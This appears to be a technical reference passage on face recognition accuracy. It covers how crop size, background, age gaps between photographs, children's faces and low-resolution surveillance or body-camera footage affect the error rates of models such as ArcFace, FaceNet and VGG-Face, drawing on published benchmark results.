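The distance between the eyes shows roughly how much a crop includes. In the tests by De Freitas Pereira and colleagues, this distance was about a third of the crop's width for ArcFace and about half for FaceNet. An adult's eyes are about 6.3 cm apart, so ArcFace's crop covers about 20 cm at the depth of the face and FaceNet's about 12 cm. A face is roughly 14 cm wide, so ArcFace's crop has room for the ears, some hair and a strip of background, while this FaceNet crop cuts off the sides of the face.

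A model's input size in pixels doesn't determine how much margin is included around the face. VGG-Face takes 224×224 pixels and OpenFace 96×96, but both can receive the same part of a photograph at different resolutions. *Cross-Domain Deep Face Matching for Real Banking Security Systems* (2018) describes a system that widened the detector's box by 22% to include the ears, chin and hair, then resized the same crop for each model. The paper reports that the wider box tends to improve matching, but this doesn't mean that the background helps, since ears and hair are part of the person.

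Some software skips the crop and shrinks the whole photograph to the network's input size. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, measured the effect on false matches, using thresholds that researchers had copied from paper to paper since 2021 for four networks, including a FaceNet. The thresholds should give a false match rate of 1%. The rate was close to that on aligned crops, but between 2.3% and 5.4% on whole photographs.

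The photographs in the three collections that Parlayıcı and colleagues used were already close portraits, so the face was only 1.10 to 1.31 times as large in the aligned crop as in the shrunken photograph. In a shrunken street scene, the face would be much smaller. The background may not be the only cause of the increase in false matches, because the faces in the whole photographs were also unaligned. Whatever the cause, an operator needs to set the threshold using images cropped the same way as those the system will compare.

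Poor cropping can also sharply reduce accuracy, even at the best threshold. *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (2026) lists 81.68% on LFW for an older set of ArcFace embeddings and 98.80% for a set regenerated with alignment. VGG-Face tolerates extra background around the face much better than ArcFace, based on the DeepFace library's scores without a detector.

### Tighter and looser crops

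A looser crop might help a network that has learned to use it. Xu, Meng and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Searching for Alignment in Face Recognition* by training the same network design with the ArcFace loss on differently cropped versions of a cleaned MS-Celeb-1M. Their tightest crop kept little more than the eyes, nose, mouth and half of the forehead and chin. Their loosest included the ears, jawline and part of the hair. They also ran an automatic search for the best crop size and vertical position.

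The table gives each crop's width relative to ArcFace's usual crop. IJB-A is a smaller predecessor of IJB-C. The last column shows how often the network ranked the right person first when the probe was a full side view.

| Crop | Relative width | LFW accuracy | FNMR on IJB-A at a 0.1% FMR | Side views identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tightest | 0.84 | 99.73% | 17.9% | 68.7% |
| ArcFace's usual crop | 1.00 | 99.72% | 12.9% | 70.4% |
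| Another published crop | 1.04 | 99.77% | 11.4% | 71.9% |
| Found by the search | 1.05 | 99.82% | 8.8% | 76.6% |
| Loosest | 1.22 | 99.77% | 12.6% | 70.7% |

On LFW, the best and worst crops differ by only six pairs in 6,000, a gap that random variation in training could easily produce. The differences are much larger on IJB-A, where the tightest crop missed twice as many genuine pairs as the best one.

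The vertical position of the crop seems to matter as well as its size. The crop found by the search is almost the same size as the other published crop but sits about a tenth of its height lower on the face, so it includes more of the chin and less hair. Its error rate on IJB-A was 2.6 percentage points lower. Xu and colleagues conclude that the chin and jawline help recognition. They suggest that a very tight crop cuts off useful parts of a side view, while a very loose one adds irrelevant detail and background.

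They also argue that hair is unhelpful when years separate two photographs, because hairstyles change. Their evidence for this is stronger with the smaller training set, CASIA-WebFace, where the loosest crop scored 90.48% on Cross-Age LFW and the best one 92.07%. With the larger set, the same two crops scored 95.47% and 95.78%, a difference of about 19 pairs. Training on more photographs may have made the network rely less on hairstyle.

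Xu and colleagues retrained the network for every crop, so these results don't show what happens when a developer uses downloaded weights with a different crop. Those weights were trained on faces of one size and position, and changing the crop changes both.

### Judging LFW pairs with the face hidden

In 2009, Kumar and colleagues asked people on the internet to judge the 6,000 LFW pairs, and averaged ten people's answers for each pair. They repeated the test with everything except the face blacked out, and again with only the face blacked out. Learned-Miller and colleagues repeat the results in their survey:

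| What people could see | Accuracy | Equivalent errors in 6,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The full photograph | 99.20% | 48 |
| A tight crop of the face | 97.53% | 148 |
| Everything except the face | 94.27% | 344 |

Removing the background tripled the number of errors. LFW photographs therefore contain strong clues outside the face, and a program given the full pictures could score well without being good at recognising faces.

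The background is only one of the clues outside the face. The pictures with hidden faces still showed hair, bodies and clothes, so people could often tell a man from a woman or an athlete from a politician. This is enough to reject many of LFW's randomly chosen impostor pairs. Some genuine pairs share a background, but Huang and colleagues write that one person's photographs tend to come from a variety of venues. Learned-Miller and colleagues also warn that many of the subjects were celebrities whom the participants had seen before. Participants may have recognized them by their hair and usual surroundings without seeing their faces.

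The 94% figure doesn't mean that the four models get their scores from the background, because a standard crop removes most of what people used in the hidden-face test. ArcFace made about 10 errors on LFW when given little more than the tight crop on which people made 148 errors. It did about as well on random pairs of MORPH mugshots, which have little scenery to distinguish one person from another. The strip around the face may still affect the results, but neither result depends on recognising a podium or a tennis court.

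### Swapping faces between photographs

Nirkin, Masi and colleagues (2017), in *On Face Segmentation, Face Swapping, and Face Perception*, ran a similar test on a recognition network called ResFace101, which is not one of the four models. Their software pasted faces from one LFW photograph into another and blended the edges and colours. In each test they altered one photograph of a pair and left the other unchanged. They tried four versions of the software:

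| Altered photograph | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.1% |
| The person's face, pasted into another photograph of the same person | 97.0–97.1% |
| The person's face, pasted into a photograph of somebody else | 86.4–92.3% |
| Somebody else's face, pasted into the person's photograph | 64.6–72.9% |

In the last row, the researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the original pair's label, even though one face now belonged to a stranger. The network scored above the 50% expected from guessing, so it used some information from the remaining hair, head shape and scenery. Its score is well below the 94% that people achieved, but the tests aren't equivalent, because people saw a black box and the network received a misleading face.

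Nirkin and colleagues conclude that both the face and its context affect machine recognition, but the third row probably exaggerates the effect of context. To fit a face into somebody else's photograph, the software had to change the face's colour and sometimes its shape, and accuracy was lowest with the most thorough version. Pasting a face into another photograph of the same person lowered accuracy by only one point, but required much smaller changes. The losses of 6 to 12 points therefore combine the effect of new surroundings with damage to the face itself.

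### Indoor and outdoor photographs

Comparisons of indoor and outdoor photographs give weaker evidence, because much else changes along with the background. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Covariates Effects on Unconstrained Face Verification*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) sorted pairs of pictures from IJB-B, the predecessor of IJB-C, by whether each picture was taken indoors or outdoors. The full test had 20.3 million pairs of photographs and video frames. The five networks they had trained did much better when both pictures were taken indoors than when one or both were taken outdoors. They published this result as curves, without error rates.

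Lu and colleagues suggest that indoor pairs did better because outdoor pictures are more often overexposed and people often take them with hand-held cameras while walking. Neither explanation involves the scenery itself. Distance may also play a part, since a face far from the camera covers few pixels. They cite earlier work in which high-resolution faces did better outdoors and low-resolution faces did better indoors. Head position doesn't explain the difference, because indoor pairs still did better when the researchers compared faces turned by similar amounts. They did not separate the effects of light, movement and distance.

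The results are also old and come from the researchers' own networks. The researchers tested VGG-Face only on the whole benchmark, where it accepted 15% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, compared with 71% for their five networks combined.

The same study has a more direct sign that background can cause false matches. Some pairs of different people had high similarity scores, and Lu and colleagues noticed that these pictures were very blurred and had similar backgrounds. When a face holds little detail, the network may rely more on the rest of the crop. The researchers lowered the scores of pairs in which the face detector had low confidence. At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, one network accepted 41.0% of genuine pairs with a 5% reduction and 47.2% with a 20% reduction. The reduction applied to all such pairs, whatever their backgrounds, so the improvement doesn't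 measure how many false matches similar backgrounds caused.

The background is a particular risk with a fixed camera, because the same wall or doorway appears behind everyone. This shared background can only make photos of different people more similar, whereas in a benchmark where each person has their own background, it makes two photos of the same person easier to match.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

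A direct test would change the background and keep the face the same. *On Background Bias in Deep Metric Learning* (2022) runs a similar test on networks that compare images of things other than faces. The researchers cut out the main object, placed it on one of 100 stock backgrounds chosen at random, and compared the network's results before and after. They repeated this five times to average out the effect of which backgrounds were chosen. *On Hallucinating Context and Background Pixels from a Face Mask* (2018) describes a way to replace the background of a portrait, leaving the face and hair unchanged and blending the new one around them.

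For the four models, a tester could start with photographs of 1,000 people, each taken on at least two occasions, and make three versions of every pair:

- both photographs on the same plain background;
- the two photographs on different backgrounds;
- both photographs on the same detailed background.

The tester should find the eyes in the original photographs and use the same crop for every version, so that detection can't affect the comparison. The threshold should stay fixed at the value that gives the chosen false match rate on the originals. If different backgrounds lower the scores of genuine pairs, the background is causing missed matches. It is causing false matches if a shared detailed background raises the scores of impostor pairs. One photograph of each person gives 499,500 impostor pairs, which is enough to satisfy the rule of thirty at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, though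 the pairs are not fully independent.

Cutting people out and blending them into new backgrounds could leave traces that affect the scores. As a control, the tester should also cut out each person and paste them back onto their original background. Repeating the test with each model's usual crop, a crop 20% wider and the whole photograph would show how the effect grows with the margin. A final run with the detector switched back on would show how many faces it misses or confuses in the new scenes.

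Testing a model with backgrounds removed can reveal differences that don't appear in results on unaltered photographs. *NearID* (2026), which trains identity embeddings but does not test face recognition models, compared training with and without blacked-out backgrounds. Both versions succeeded about 99% of the time on its main test with full images. With the backgrounds removed, agreement with a reference measure was 0.64 for the version trained with blacked-out backgrounds and 0.39 for the other.

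## How well do the models match photographs taken years apart?

Good models still match most photographs of an adult taken ten years apart, but they miss more matches as the gap grows, and photographs of children become hard to match after much shorter gaps. In *Synthetic Face Ageing* (Yao, Farooq and colleagues, 2024), a network tested at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 missed 1.7% of genuine pairs taken a year apart and 11.1% of those taken 40 years apart.

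### What counts as an age effect?

Researchers use the term "aging" for three things. The first is the number of years between two photographs of the same person. The second is how old the people are, since a model may make more errors on 70-year-olds than on 30-year-olds even when it compares photographs taken on the same day. The third is the use of software to make faces look older or younger, which researchers study because real photographs spanning decades are scarce.

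Years between photographs mostly lower genuine scores. Medvedev, Shadmand and Gonçalves (2024), in *Young Labeled Faces in the Wild (YLFW)*, explain that an adult's face changes mainly in its soft tissue, such as skin texture and wrinkles, while a child's skull also changes shape, and these changes alter the embedding. Deng and colleagues found that age gaps significantly widen the angle between two embeddings of the same person, and that the best threshold shifts accordingly. An operator who keeps a threshold fitted to recent photographs will therefore miss more matches with old ones.

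People's ages can also affect impostor scores. Albiero, Bowyer and colleagues (2020) found in *Does Face Recognition Accuracy Get Better With Age?* that two strangers usually score lower when their ages differ. Some age groups also have higher impostor scores than others. Networks may be worse at telling small children or old people apart because the training data included few of them, or because their faces share strong features, such as round cheeks or deep wrinkles, that mask individual differences.

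### How CALFW and AgeDB-30 are built

LFW is a poor test of ageing. Its genuine pairs are 4.94 years apart on average and its impostor pairs 14.85 years, so the age gap alone helps tell them apart. In *Cross-Age LFW*, Zheng and colleagues tested a simple rule that calls a pair genuine if the two faces have the same sex and race and look no more than ten years apart. The rule classifies 86.23% of LFW pairs correctly without comparing any facial features.

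For Cross-Age LFW (CALFW), Zheng and colleagues asked 300 student volunteers to search the web for photographs of the people in LFW, adding words such as "young", "old" and "childhood" to each name. The researchers checked the labels by hand and estimated everyone's age with the program DEX. For each person they chose the two photographs furthest apart in estimated age, and drew impostor pairs at random from people of the same sex and race. The average gaps are 16.61 years for genuine pairs and 16.14 for impostor pairs. On CALFW the simple rule gets only 51.80% right, even with its age limit raised to 26 years.

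The real age gaps in CALFW's genuine pairs are probably smaller than the estimated ones. *AgeDB* (Moschoglou, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2017) tested DEX on photographs with known ages and found an average error of 13.1 years. Choosing the pair with the largest estimated gap also favours pairs in which DEX underestimated the age in one photograph and overestimated it in the other.

Moschoglou and colleagues avoided this problem by searching for photographs by hand and keeping only those whose captions established the person's exact age. Their dataset, AgeDB, has 16,488 images of 568 famous people, aged from 1 to 101. They made four tests of 6,000 pairs each from it, with age gaps of 5, 10, 20 and 30 years. The 30-year test is called AgeDB-30. In each test, genuine and impostor pairs have the same gap, so the gap doesn't reveal whether two photographs show the same person.

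The four tests show how accuracy changes with the gap. The table gives results for VGG-Face, using its best layer at each gap, and for networks trained with two other losses:

| Gap | VGG-Face | Center Loss | Marginal Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 93.4% | 95.9% | 98.1% |
| 10 years | 92.2% | 95.1% | 97.9% |
| 20 years | 89.1% | 93.1% | 97.1% |
| 30 years | 85.1% | 90.7% | 95.7% |

All three networks made about 2.3 times as many errors on photographs taken 30 years apart as on those taken 5 years apart, although their error rates at 5 years ranged from 1.9% to 6.6%. A better network therefore makes fewer errors at every gap, but its error rate may grow by the same factor as a worse network's.

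### Scores on the two benchmarks

Google's FaceNet paper predates both benchmarks, so it has no score for either. The DeepFace library has scores for an open-source FaceNet, but they also reflect the library's pipeline. The closest controlled evidence is Deng and colleagues' comparison of FaceNet's triplet loss with the ArcFace loss.

| Network and training set | LFW | CALFW | AgeDB-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
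| VGG-Face | 97.85% | 86.50% | 85.1% |
| Triplet loss, CASIA-WebFace | 98.98% | – | 89.98% |
| ArcFace, CASIA-WebFace | 99.53% | – | 95.15% |
| ArcFace, MS1MV2 | 99.83% | 95.80% | 98.08% |
| MagFace, MS1MV2 | 99.80% | 95.80% | 98.01% |
| AdaFace, MS1MV2 | 99.83% | 95.75% | 97.89% |

The last three rows come from Medvedev and colleagues, who tested public networks of the same design. Deng and colleagues reported 95.45% on CALFW for a larger ArcFace network. ArcFace scores about the same as the newer MagFace and AdaFace on both benchmarks. People do much worse on CALFW, scoring 82.32% individually and 86.50% when their answers are pooled.

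The training set makes a large difference on AgeDB-30. *When Age-Invariant Face Recognition Meets Face Age Synthesis* (2022) introduces MTLFace, which learns recognition and artificial ageing together, and reports that it scores 96.45%, compared with 95.15% for ArcFace. That ArcFace score matches the one for the network trained on CASIA-WebFace. The ArcFace network trained on MS1MV2 scores 98.08% without any special treatment of age.

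The drop from LFW to CALFW isn't all due to ageing, because CALFW's impostors are also harder. VGG-Face lost about as much on Fine-Grained LFW, where only the impostors are harder.

The remaining errors on CALFW may be due more to the benchmark than to the models. ArcFace makes about 250 errors on CALFW and 115 on AgeDB-30, although the gaps between photographs are much longer in AgeDB-30. At a false match rate of 1%, ArcFace rejects 7.6% of CALFW's genuine pairs. At 10%, it still rejects 5.7%, or about 170 pairs, and the other networks Medvedev and colleagues tested have similar rates. These pairs score no higher than many pairs of strangers, as we would expect if the photographs were mislabelled. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some names may be wrong, but somebody would have to inspect the pairs to find out how many.

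### Errors by years elapsed

Yao and colleagues measured missed matches at a fixed false match rate on B3FD, a collection of 375,592 web photographs of 53,759 people. They used a pre-trained network that they had tuned further on celebrity portraits:

| Gap | FNMR at a 0.1% FMR |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.7% |
| 5 years | 2.8% |
| 10 years | 5.1% |
| 20 years | 5.9% |
| 30 years | 9.5% |
| 40 years | 11.1% |

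Ageing is probably not the only cause of this increase. B3FD combines two web-scraped collections, and some wrong labels may remain despite cleaning with software. Photographs from 40 years ago also come from different cameras and are often of lower quality. The rise is large between 5 and 10 years but small between 10 and 20, possibly because different people contribute pairs at each gap.

### Mugshots of the same people

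Police photographs are better suited to separating ageing from these other changes, because officers photograph repeat offenders many times in similar conditions. Deb, Best-Rowden and Jain (2017), in *Face Recognition Performance Under Aging*, used 147,784 mugshots of 18,007 people from a Florida sheriff's office and 82,450 of 9,572 people from the Michigan State Police. They compared each person's earliest photograph with all the later ones, using two commercial systems. For each person they fitted a line:

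score = π₀ + π₁ × years elapsed + ε

Here π₀ is the person's starting level, π₁ is the yearly change and ε is the scatter of individual photographs around the line. Scores are measured in standard deviations of all genuine scores. One system's scores fell by an average of 0.14 standard deviations a year on the Florida mugshots and 0.11 on the Michigan ones. The other system was tested only on the Michigan mugshots, where its scores fell by 0.10 a year.

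At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the lines for 99% of people stayed above the threshold for up to 10.5 years in the Florida set and 8.5 years in the Michigan set. An earlier study by Best-Rowden and Jain found limits of 6.5 years on the same Florida set and 5.5 years on another collection. Between the two studies, the vendor released a new version of the system used on the Florida set. The new version's genuine scores fell slightly faster than the old one's, but they were more widely separated from impostor scores, so they took longer to reach the threshold.

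The 99% figure in the earlier result refers to people's fitted lines after six years, and a single photograph can score well below its owner's line. MSUToday (2017), Michigan State University's news site, was therefore too generous in summarising the result as 99% of face images still being recognisable. Deb and colleagues' published estimates for Florida imply that roughly 2% to 3% of individual comparisons would fall below the threshold after 10.5 years. This calculation assumes that the scatter is normally distributed, which the researchers found is not quite true.

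The evidence for downloadable models covers shorter periods. Albiero and colleagues found that the scores of FaceNet, ArcFace and a network trained on VGGFace2 all declined on MORPH mugshots as the time between photographs increased. But *Face Recognition In Children* (2022) reports that MORPH's photographs span only five years, with an average of 164 days between captures. *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ* (2025) also found that scores declined gradually for both commercial and open-source algorithms. In the same study, some changes in head angle pushed a commercial system's scores below its threshold.

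### Older adults

Until about 2018, most studies found that older people were easier to recognise. Albiero and colleagues found the opposite for modern networks. They divided the people in MORPH into three age groups, after correcting or removing 1,708 people with inconsistent birth dates, one of whom had six different ones. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the networks accepted these shares of genuine pairs:

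| Network | Ages 16–29 | Ages 30–49 | Ages 50–70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | 96.94% | 96.94% | 90.51% |
| ArcFace | 99.89% | 99.95% | 99.95% |

FaceNet also did worst on the oldest group, mainly because impostor scores were higher. Genuine scores differed less. ArcFace seems unaffected when each group has its own threshold, but it needed a higher one for the oldest people. An operator who uses one threshold for everyone would get more false matches among older people, even with ArcFace.

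The researchers also tested the same photographs with an older method that compares local patterns of light and dark. It did worst on the youngest people, as in earlier studies, so the reversal comes from the new networks and not from MORPH.

It is still unclear why the models perform worse on older people. Older faces made up only 12% to 15% of the three training sets, but this shortage does not seem to explain the gap. When Albiero and colleagues tuned the VGGFace2 network on older faces, its acceptance rate for older people fell to 80.75%, lower than after tuning on young or middle-aged faces. Models trained on equal numbers from each age group also usually performed worse on the oldest group. MORPH has too few women over 50 to analyze separately.

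Albiero and colleagues cite similar 2017 results from Patrick Grother of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), who set a threshold to give an overall false match rate of 1 in 10,000. People in their seventies had a higher false match rate than people in their twenties (5% compared with 1%) but a lower false non-match rate (2% compared with 5%). The false match rates within each group are probably so much higher than the overall rate because people of the same age and background look more alike than random strangers. Older people can be easier to match with their own photographs but also easier to confuse with each other. This may explain part of the disagreement with earlier studies, which mostly looked at pairs of photographs of the same person.

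### Children

Medvedev and colleagues built YLFW, a children's version of LFW, with 3,000 genuine and 3,000 impostor pairs from 3,069 children. The children are not celebrities, so they are unlikely to appear in the usual training sets. ArcFace's accuracy was 97.13%, or about 172 errors, compared with 10 errors on LFW. At a false match rate of 1%, it missed 7.3% of genuine pairs, up from 0.2% on LFW.

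YLFW doesn't control the time between photographs, so it mainly measures how hard children are to tell apart. But the task is easier than it could be, because 1,800 of the impostor pairs combine children of different races. ArcFace wrongly accepted 0.6% of those pairs, compared with 6.5% of same-race impostor pairs.

Five student volunteers did much worse than ArcFace on the same pairs. They recognised 82% of the pairs that showed the same person and wrongly matched 7.6% of the pairs that showed different people, while ArcFace recognised 97% and wrongly matched 3%.

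Training on children's faces can help. Medvedev and colleagues trained a network with the ArcFace loss on MS1MV2, then trained it again with photographs of 2,000 children added. Accuracy on 1,200 pairs of photographs of other children rose from 93.66% to 97.41%, and accuracy on LFW did not fall. But the public ArcFace network scored 96.75% on the same pairs, about eight fewer correct answers, so a developer who downloads a good model may gain little from this extra training.

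*Longitudinal Study of Child Face Recognition* (2017) followed the same children over time and found that FaceNet's genuine scores fell by 0.22 standard deviations a year, about twice the rate for the Michigan adults. The comparison is rough because each study uses the standard deviation of its own scores. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, 99% of the children stayed above the match threshold for only two years with FaceNet and two and a half with a commercial system.

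*Longitudinal Evaluation of Child Face Recognition and the Impact of Underlying Age* (2024) tested MagFace on children followed for up to eight years. Matches dropped noticeably once more than four years had passed. This drop came later than in the other study, perhaps because the network was better, but the two studies also used different children and different measures.

### Can generated ageing replace real photographs?

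Photographs of the same people over decades are hard to collect, so researchers would like to generate them. Yao and colleagues tested SAM, CUSP and AgeTransGAN, three programs that change the apparent age of a face. SAM came closest to the requested age, and AgeTransGAN best preserved the person's identity. Genuine scores fell with all three as the requested age rose. Scores also fell when the programs aged a face and then made it young again, which means the software itself was making the person harder to recognize.

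Yao and colleagues used ArcFace to compare real and generated ageing. They took real pairs from B3FD and used SAM to age the face in the earlier photograph to the person's age in the later one. ArcFace's performance fell as the age gap grew for both kinds of pair, but slightly less for the generated ones. They published this comparison only as curves.

The similar curves don't prove that SAM imitates ageing well. In a real pair, the camera, pose and lighting also change over the years, whereas SAM starts from a single photograph and leaves much of this unchanged. Generated pairs should therefore be considerably easier to match. They are only slightly easier, which suggests that some of their difficulty comes from damage done by the software. The age edits in *OODFace* had a similar problem. An operator can't use scores on generated images to estimate error rates on real ones.

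Generated images may be more useful for training. Yao and colleagues added generated images of faces aged to 55 to the network's tuning data, and its false non-match rate on real pairs 40 years apart fell from 11.1% to 7.8%. But the rate for pairs one year apart also fell, from 1.7% to 0.9%, a proportionally larger drop. The generated images doubled the tuning data, so part of the gain may come from having more images of any kind. Tuning the network on the same number of extra images without ageing would show how large that part is.

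Generated faces can also help to rank models. In *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) ran 24 models on 12 collections of generated faces and seven real benchmarks. The two best collections, MorphFace and Vec2Face, ranked the models about as consistently as the real benchmarks did. The models' accuracies on these two collections differed from those on CALFW and AgeDB-30 by an average of 1.5 to 2 percentage points. That difference is about as large as ArcFace's error rate on AgeDB-30, so the collections are better for choosing between models than for predicting error rates.

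### Old identity photographs and missing children

The mugshot results suggest that an adult's identity photograph could stay usable for about ten years at most with the commercial systems of 2017. Current networks can probably match photographs taken further apart, because they separate people more widely, but the long-gap tests of ArcFace use celebrity photographs rather than identity photographs. An operator who sees more missed matches with old photographs can ask for new ones.

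Suppose a child disappeared at the age of four, and eight years later the police must search a gallery of 100,000 children with a photograph from before the disappearance. At a false match rate of 1%, the search would wrongly return about 1,000 children. ArcFace missed 7.3% of genuine pairs at this rate on YLFW, and an eight-year gap would probably make it miss a good deal more. A stricter threshold shortens the list but is more likely to exclude the right child. The volunteers' results on YLFW suggest that people can't reliably sort such a list by eye, so a likely match needs confirmation from records or a DNA test.

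Investigators should search with the most recent photograph they have, and with several if possible. They can also add an artificially aged version, but the software applies only typical changes and can't account for how this child's weight, hair or health has changed. Each extra image also adds false matches, so a search with the original and four aged versions could return up to five times as many strangers as the original alone.

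## What happens with surveillance footage and large databases?

Accuracy falls steeply on footage from distant cameras, and a larger database gives each search more chances of a false match. *TransFIRA+* (Tu, Narayan and colleagues, 2026) tested a public ArcFace network at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. The network accepted 95.6% of same-person comparisons on IJB-C but only 19.2% on BRIAR, a collection of long-range surveillance video.

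### What a distant camera records

The further a person stands from the camera, the fewer pixels their face covers. If a camera records 1,920 pixels across a 60° view, the picture is about 23 metres wide at a distance of 20 metres. That gives 83 pixels per metre, so a face 14 cm wide covers about 12 pixels. The software has to enlarge the picture almost sevenfold to fill ArcFace's 112-pixel crop, which adds no detail.

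Movement and compression remove more detail. Someone walking across the view at 1.4 metres per second moves almost 5 cm during an exposure of 1/30 of a second, which blurs the face by about a third of its width. Video compression typically works on small blocks of pixels and discards their finest detail first. When a face is only 12 pixels wide, that detail may include the eyes and mouth.

Security cameras also tend to film people from above. A camera mounted three metres up is about 1.4 metres above most faces, so it films someone two metres away at a downward angle of 35° and someone ten metres away at 8°. The faces that appear largest in a fixed camera's footage are therefore the ones filmed at the steepest angles.

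*Surveillance Face Recognition Challenge* (Cheng, Zhu and Gong, 2018) shows that landmark software can misplace the eyes and mouth on small, blurred faces. The pipeline then crops the face wrongly, which makes an already poor image harder for the network to recognize.

### How QMUL-SurvFace was captured

Cheng and colleagues built QMUL-SurvFace from 17 existing collections for person re-identification, which means recognising someone across cameras from their whole body. The cameras had filmed members of the public, who made no effort to face them, in several countries. The researchers ran a face detector on 881,065 images of people, and annotators removed false detections and scenes from films and television. This left 463,507 faces, averaging 24 pixels high and 20 wide, from 15,573 people.

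The detector found a face in only 52.6% of the images. It failed on many with heavy blur, poor light or extreme head angles, so the benchmark leaves out much of the worst footage.

The researchers trained several network designs on web photographs, then fine-tuned them on surveillance images of 5,319 people. On images of other people, at a false match rate of 1%, FaceNet accepted 40.3% of same-person pairs and VGG-Face 20.1%. Networks without such fine-tuning do badly. *Cross-Resolution Learning for Face Recognition* (2019) reports accuracies of 56% to 72% (guessing would give 50%), and the DeepFace library's models had AUCs of only 0.62 to 0.71.

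### Why a shrunken photograph is easier

Researchers often imitate surveillance images by shrinking good photographs. Reducing a face from 240×200 pixels to 24×20 averages 100 original pixels into each new one, which cuts random noise about tenfold. The face also stays still, well lit and turned towards the camera. A real surveillance camera adds noise and compression to a face that is already small.

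Cheng and colleagues compared shrunken web photographs with real surveillance images in a watch-list test. The gallery held 3,000 people, and most probes showed people who were not on the list. The false alarm rate is the share of searches for these unlisted people that still return a match. At a false alarm rate of 30%, their best network, CentreFace, found the right person for 39.9% of shrunken web photographs and 27.3% of real surveillance images. At 10%, the results were almost equal, at 14.0% and 13.8%. The network for the shrunken photographs was fine-tuned on less than half as many images, which may hide part of the difference.

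Shrinking the web training photographs to the size of surveillance images did not help CentreFace (27.0% compared with 27.3%). Software that enlarges faces and fills in plausible detail did not help either, and slightly lowered FaceNet's result, from 12.7% to between 12.0% and 12.3%.

The number of pixels is also a poor predictor of accuracy within the collection. CentreFace did better on faces up to 20 pixels wide than on wider ones, while another network, SphereFace, did much worse on the smaller faces.

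### The same distance with a zoom lens

In *GaitFace*, Komaty, Luevano and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of distance from that of low resolution. They enrolled 70 volunteers using phone videos and filmed them outdoors from 100 metres away. A zoom lens captured faces at about 210×250 pixels, while ordinary lenses captured them at 18×22, with the eyes only four pixels apart.

The researchers tested four networks, all newer than the four models in this reference, with thresholds set on IJB-C. With the zoom lens, the networks accepted at least 97.5% of genuine matches at the threshold for a 0.1% false match rate. Without it, the best result from the ground floor was about 80%, even at the looser 1% threshold and with 40 video frames combined. The actual false match rate on such blurred faces may be higher than 1%.

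Without zoom, a camera on the third floor gave equal error rates of 37% to 44%, close to guessing. The viewing angle was probably not the main cause. The zoom camera was on the same floor, about 10 metres up, and its downward angle to people 100 metres away was only 5° or 6°.

LVFace, the largest of the networks, was the most accurate when the camera had the zoom lens and the least accurate when the camera was on the third floor without it. An operator therefore can't rely on scores from good photographs to choose a model for distant cameras.

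### BWCFace and police body-worn cameras

A body-worn camera is usually much closer to the face, but it moves with the officer. For *BWCFace* (2020), Almadan, Krishnan and Rattani filmed 132 students at Wichita State University with a camera on a research assistant's chest. They recorded two 30-second high-definition clips of each student, one in an office and one in daylight, 10 to 15 minutes apart. The students talked, moved their heads and changed expression. A detector extracted about 178,000 face images from the clips.

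The researchers trained two network designs, ResNet-50 and SENet-50, on VGGFace2 and MS1MV2. They put 12 images of each student in the gallery and used 100 others as probes. Then they fine-tuned the networks on 30 of the students and tested them on the rest. The table shows how often ResNet-50, trained on MS1MV2 with a softmax loss, ranked the right person first:

| Gallery | Probe | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
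|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Office | 28.2% | 96.4% |
| Daylight | Daylight | 30.5% | 99.1% |
| Daylight | Office | 2.3% | 85.0% |
| Office | Daylight | 2.1% | 95.2% |

Before fine-tuning, the best result for any network was 33.9% when the lighting was the same and 3.9% when it differed, compared with 0.8% for guessing. Almadan and colleagues suggest that web photographs don't represent body-camera images well enough.

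That is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the same-lighting test, the gallery and probe images came from the same 30-second clip, so a working pipeline should have matched most of them. *BWCFace* describes detection and resizing but no alignment, and a crop that did not suit the networks could explain much of the failure. A network can hardly learn to tell faces apart in general from photographs of 30 people, but they may be enough for it to adapt to a new crop. On 20 people filmed with a different body camera, the networks scored 21% to 30% before fine-tuning and 95.6% to 99.0% after it.

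After fine-tuning, changing the lighting still raised ResNet-50's error rate for office probes from 3.6% to 15.0%. The ArcFace version did worse, identifying 93.4% of those probes in the same lighting and 75.2% when the lighting changed. The location changed along with the lighting, so the background may have contributed to the errors. Police would usually search with a mugshot or licence photograph taken years earlier, which is harder than matching clips recorded minutes apart.

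### Long-range video: BRIAR and IJB-S

Zoom lenses help less over longer distances, because warm air bends light unevenly and makes the image shimmer. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) describes BRIAR, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA that aims to identify people from 300 metres or more, through turbulent air, or from cameras on towers and drones pointed down at more than 20°.

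Tu and colleagues compared InsightFace's ArcFace network, which had learned from web photographs, with a network trained on BRIAR footage using the CosFace loss. Each comparison used a template, the average of the embeddings from many frames of one person. The table gives the share of genuine comparisons accepted at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000:

| Network | Frames used | BRIAR | IJB-C |
|---|---|---|---|
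| ArcFace, web photographs | All, equally | 19.2% | 95.6% |
| ArcFace, web photographs | Selected and weighted | 75.1% | 96.9% |
| CosFace, BRIAR footage | All, equally | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| CosFace, BRIAR footage | Selected and weighted | 92.7% | 97.1% |

Training on similar footage made a large difference, although the CosFace network also has a different design. Dropping bad frames helped ArcFace almost as much. The researchers trained a second network to predict whether a frame's embedding lies closer to the right person's average than to anybody else's. They discarded frames that failed this test and gave more weight to the most reliable of the rest.

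Choosing frames by eye would not work as well, because a network may recognise a blurred face and fail on a clear one, as Tu, Narayan and colleagues (2025) point out in *TransFIRA*.

The gain for ArcFace is slightly overstated. The published rates are consistent with 260 genuine comparisons using all frames but only 249 after frame selection, which suggests that 11 comparisons had no usable frame. Counting those as misses lowers the rate after selection from 75.1% to 71.9%. The frame selector was trained on BRIAR footage of other people, so an operator would need labelled footage from similar cameras to copy the method.

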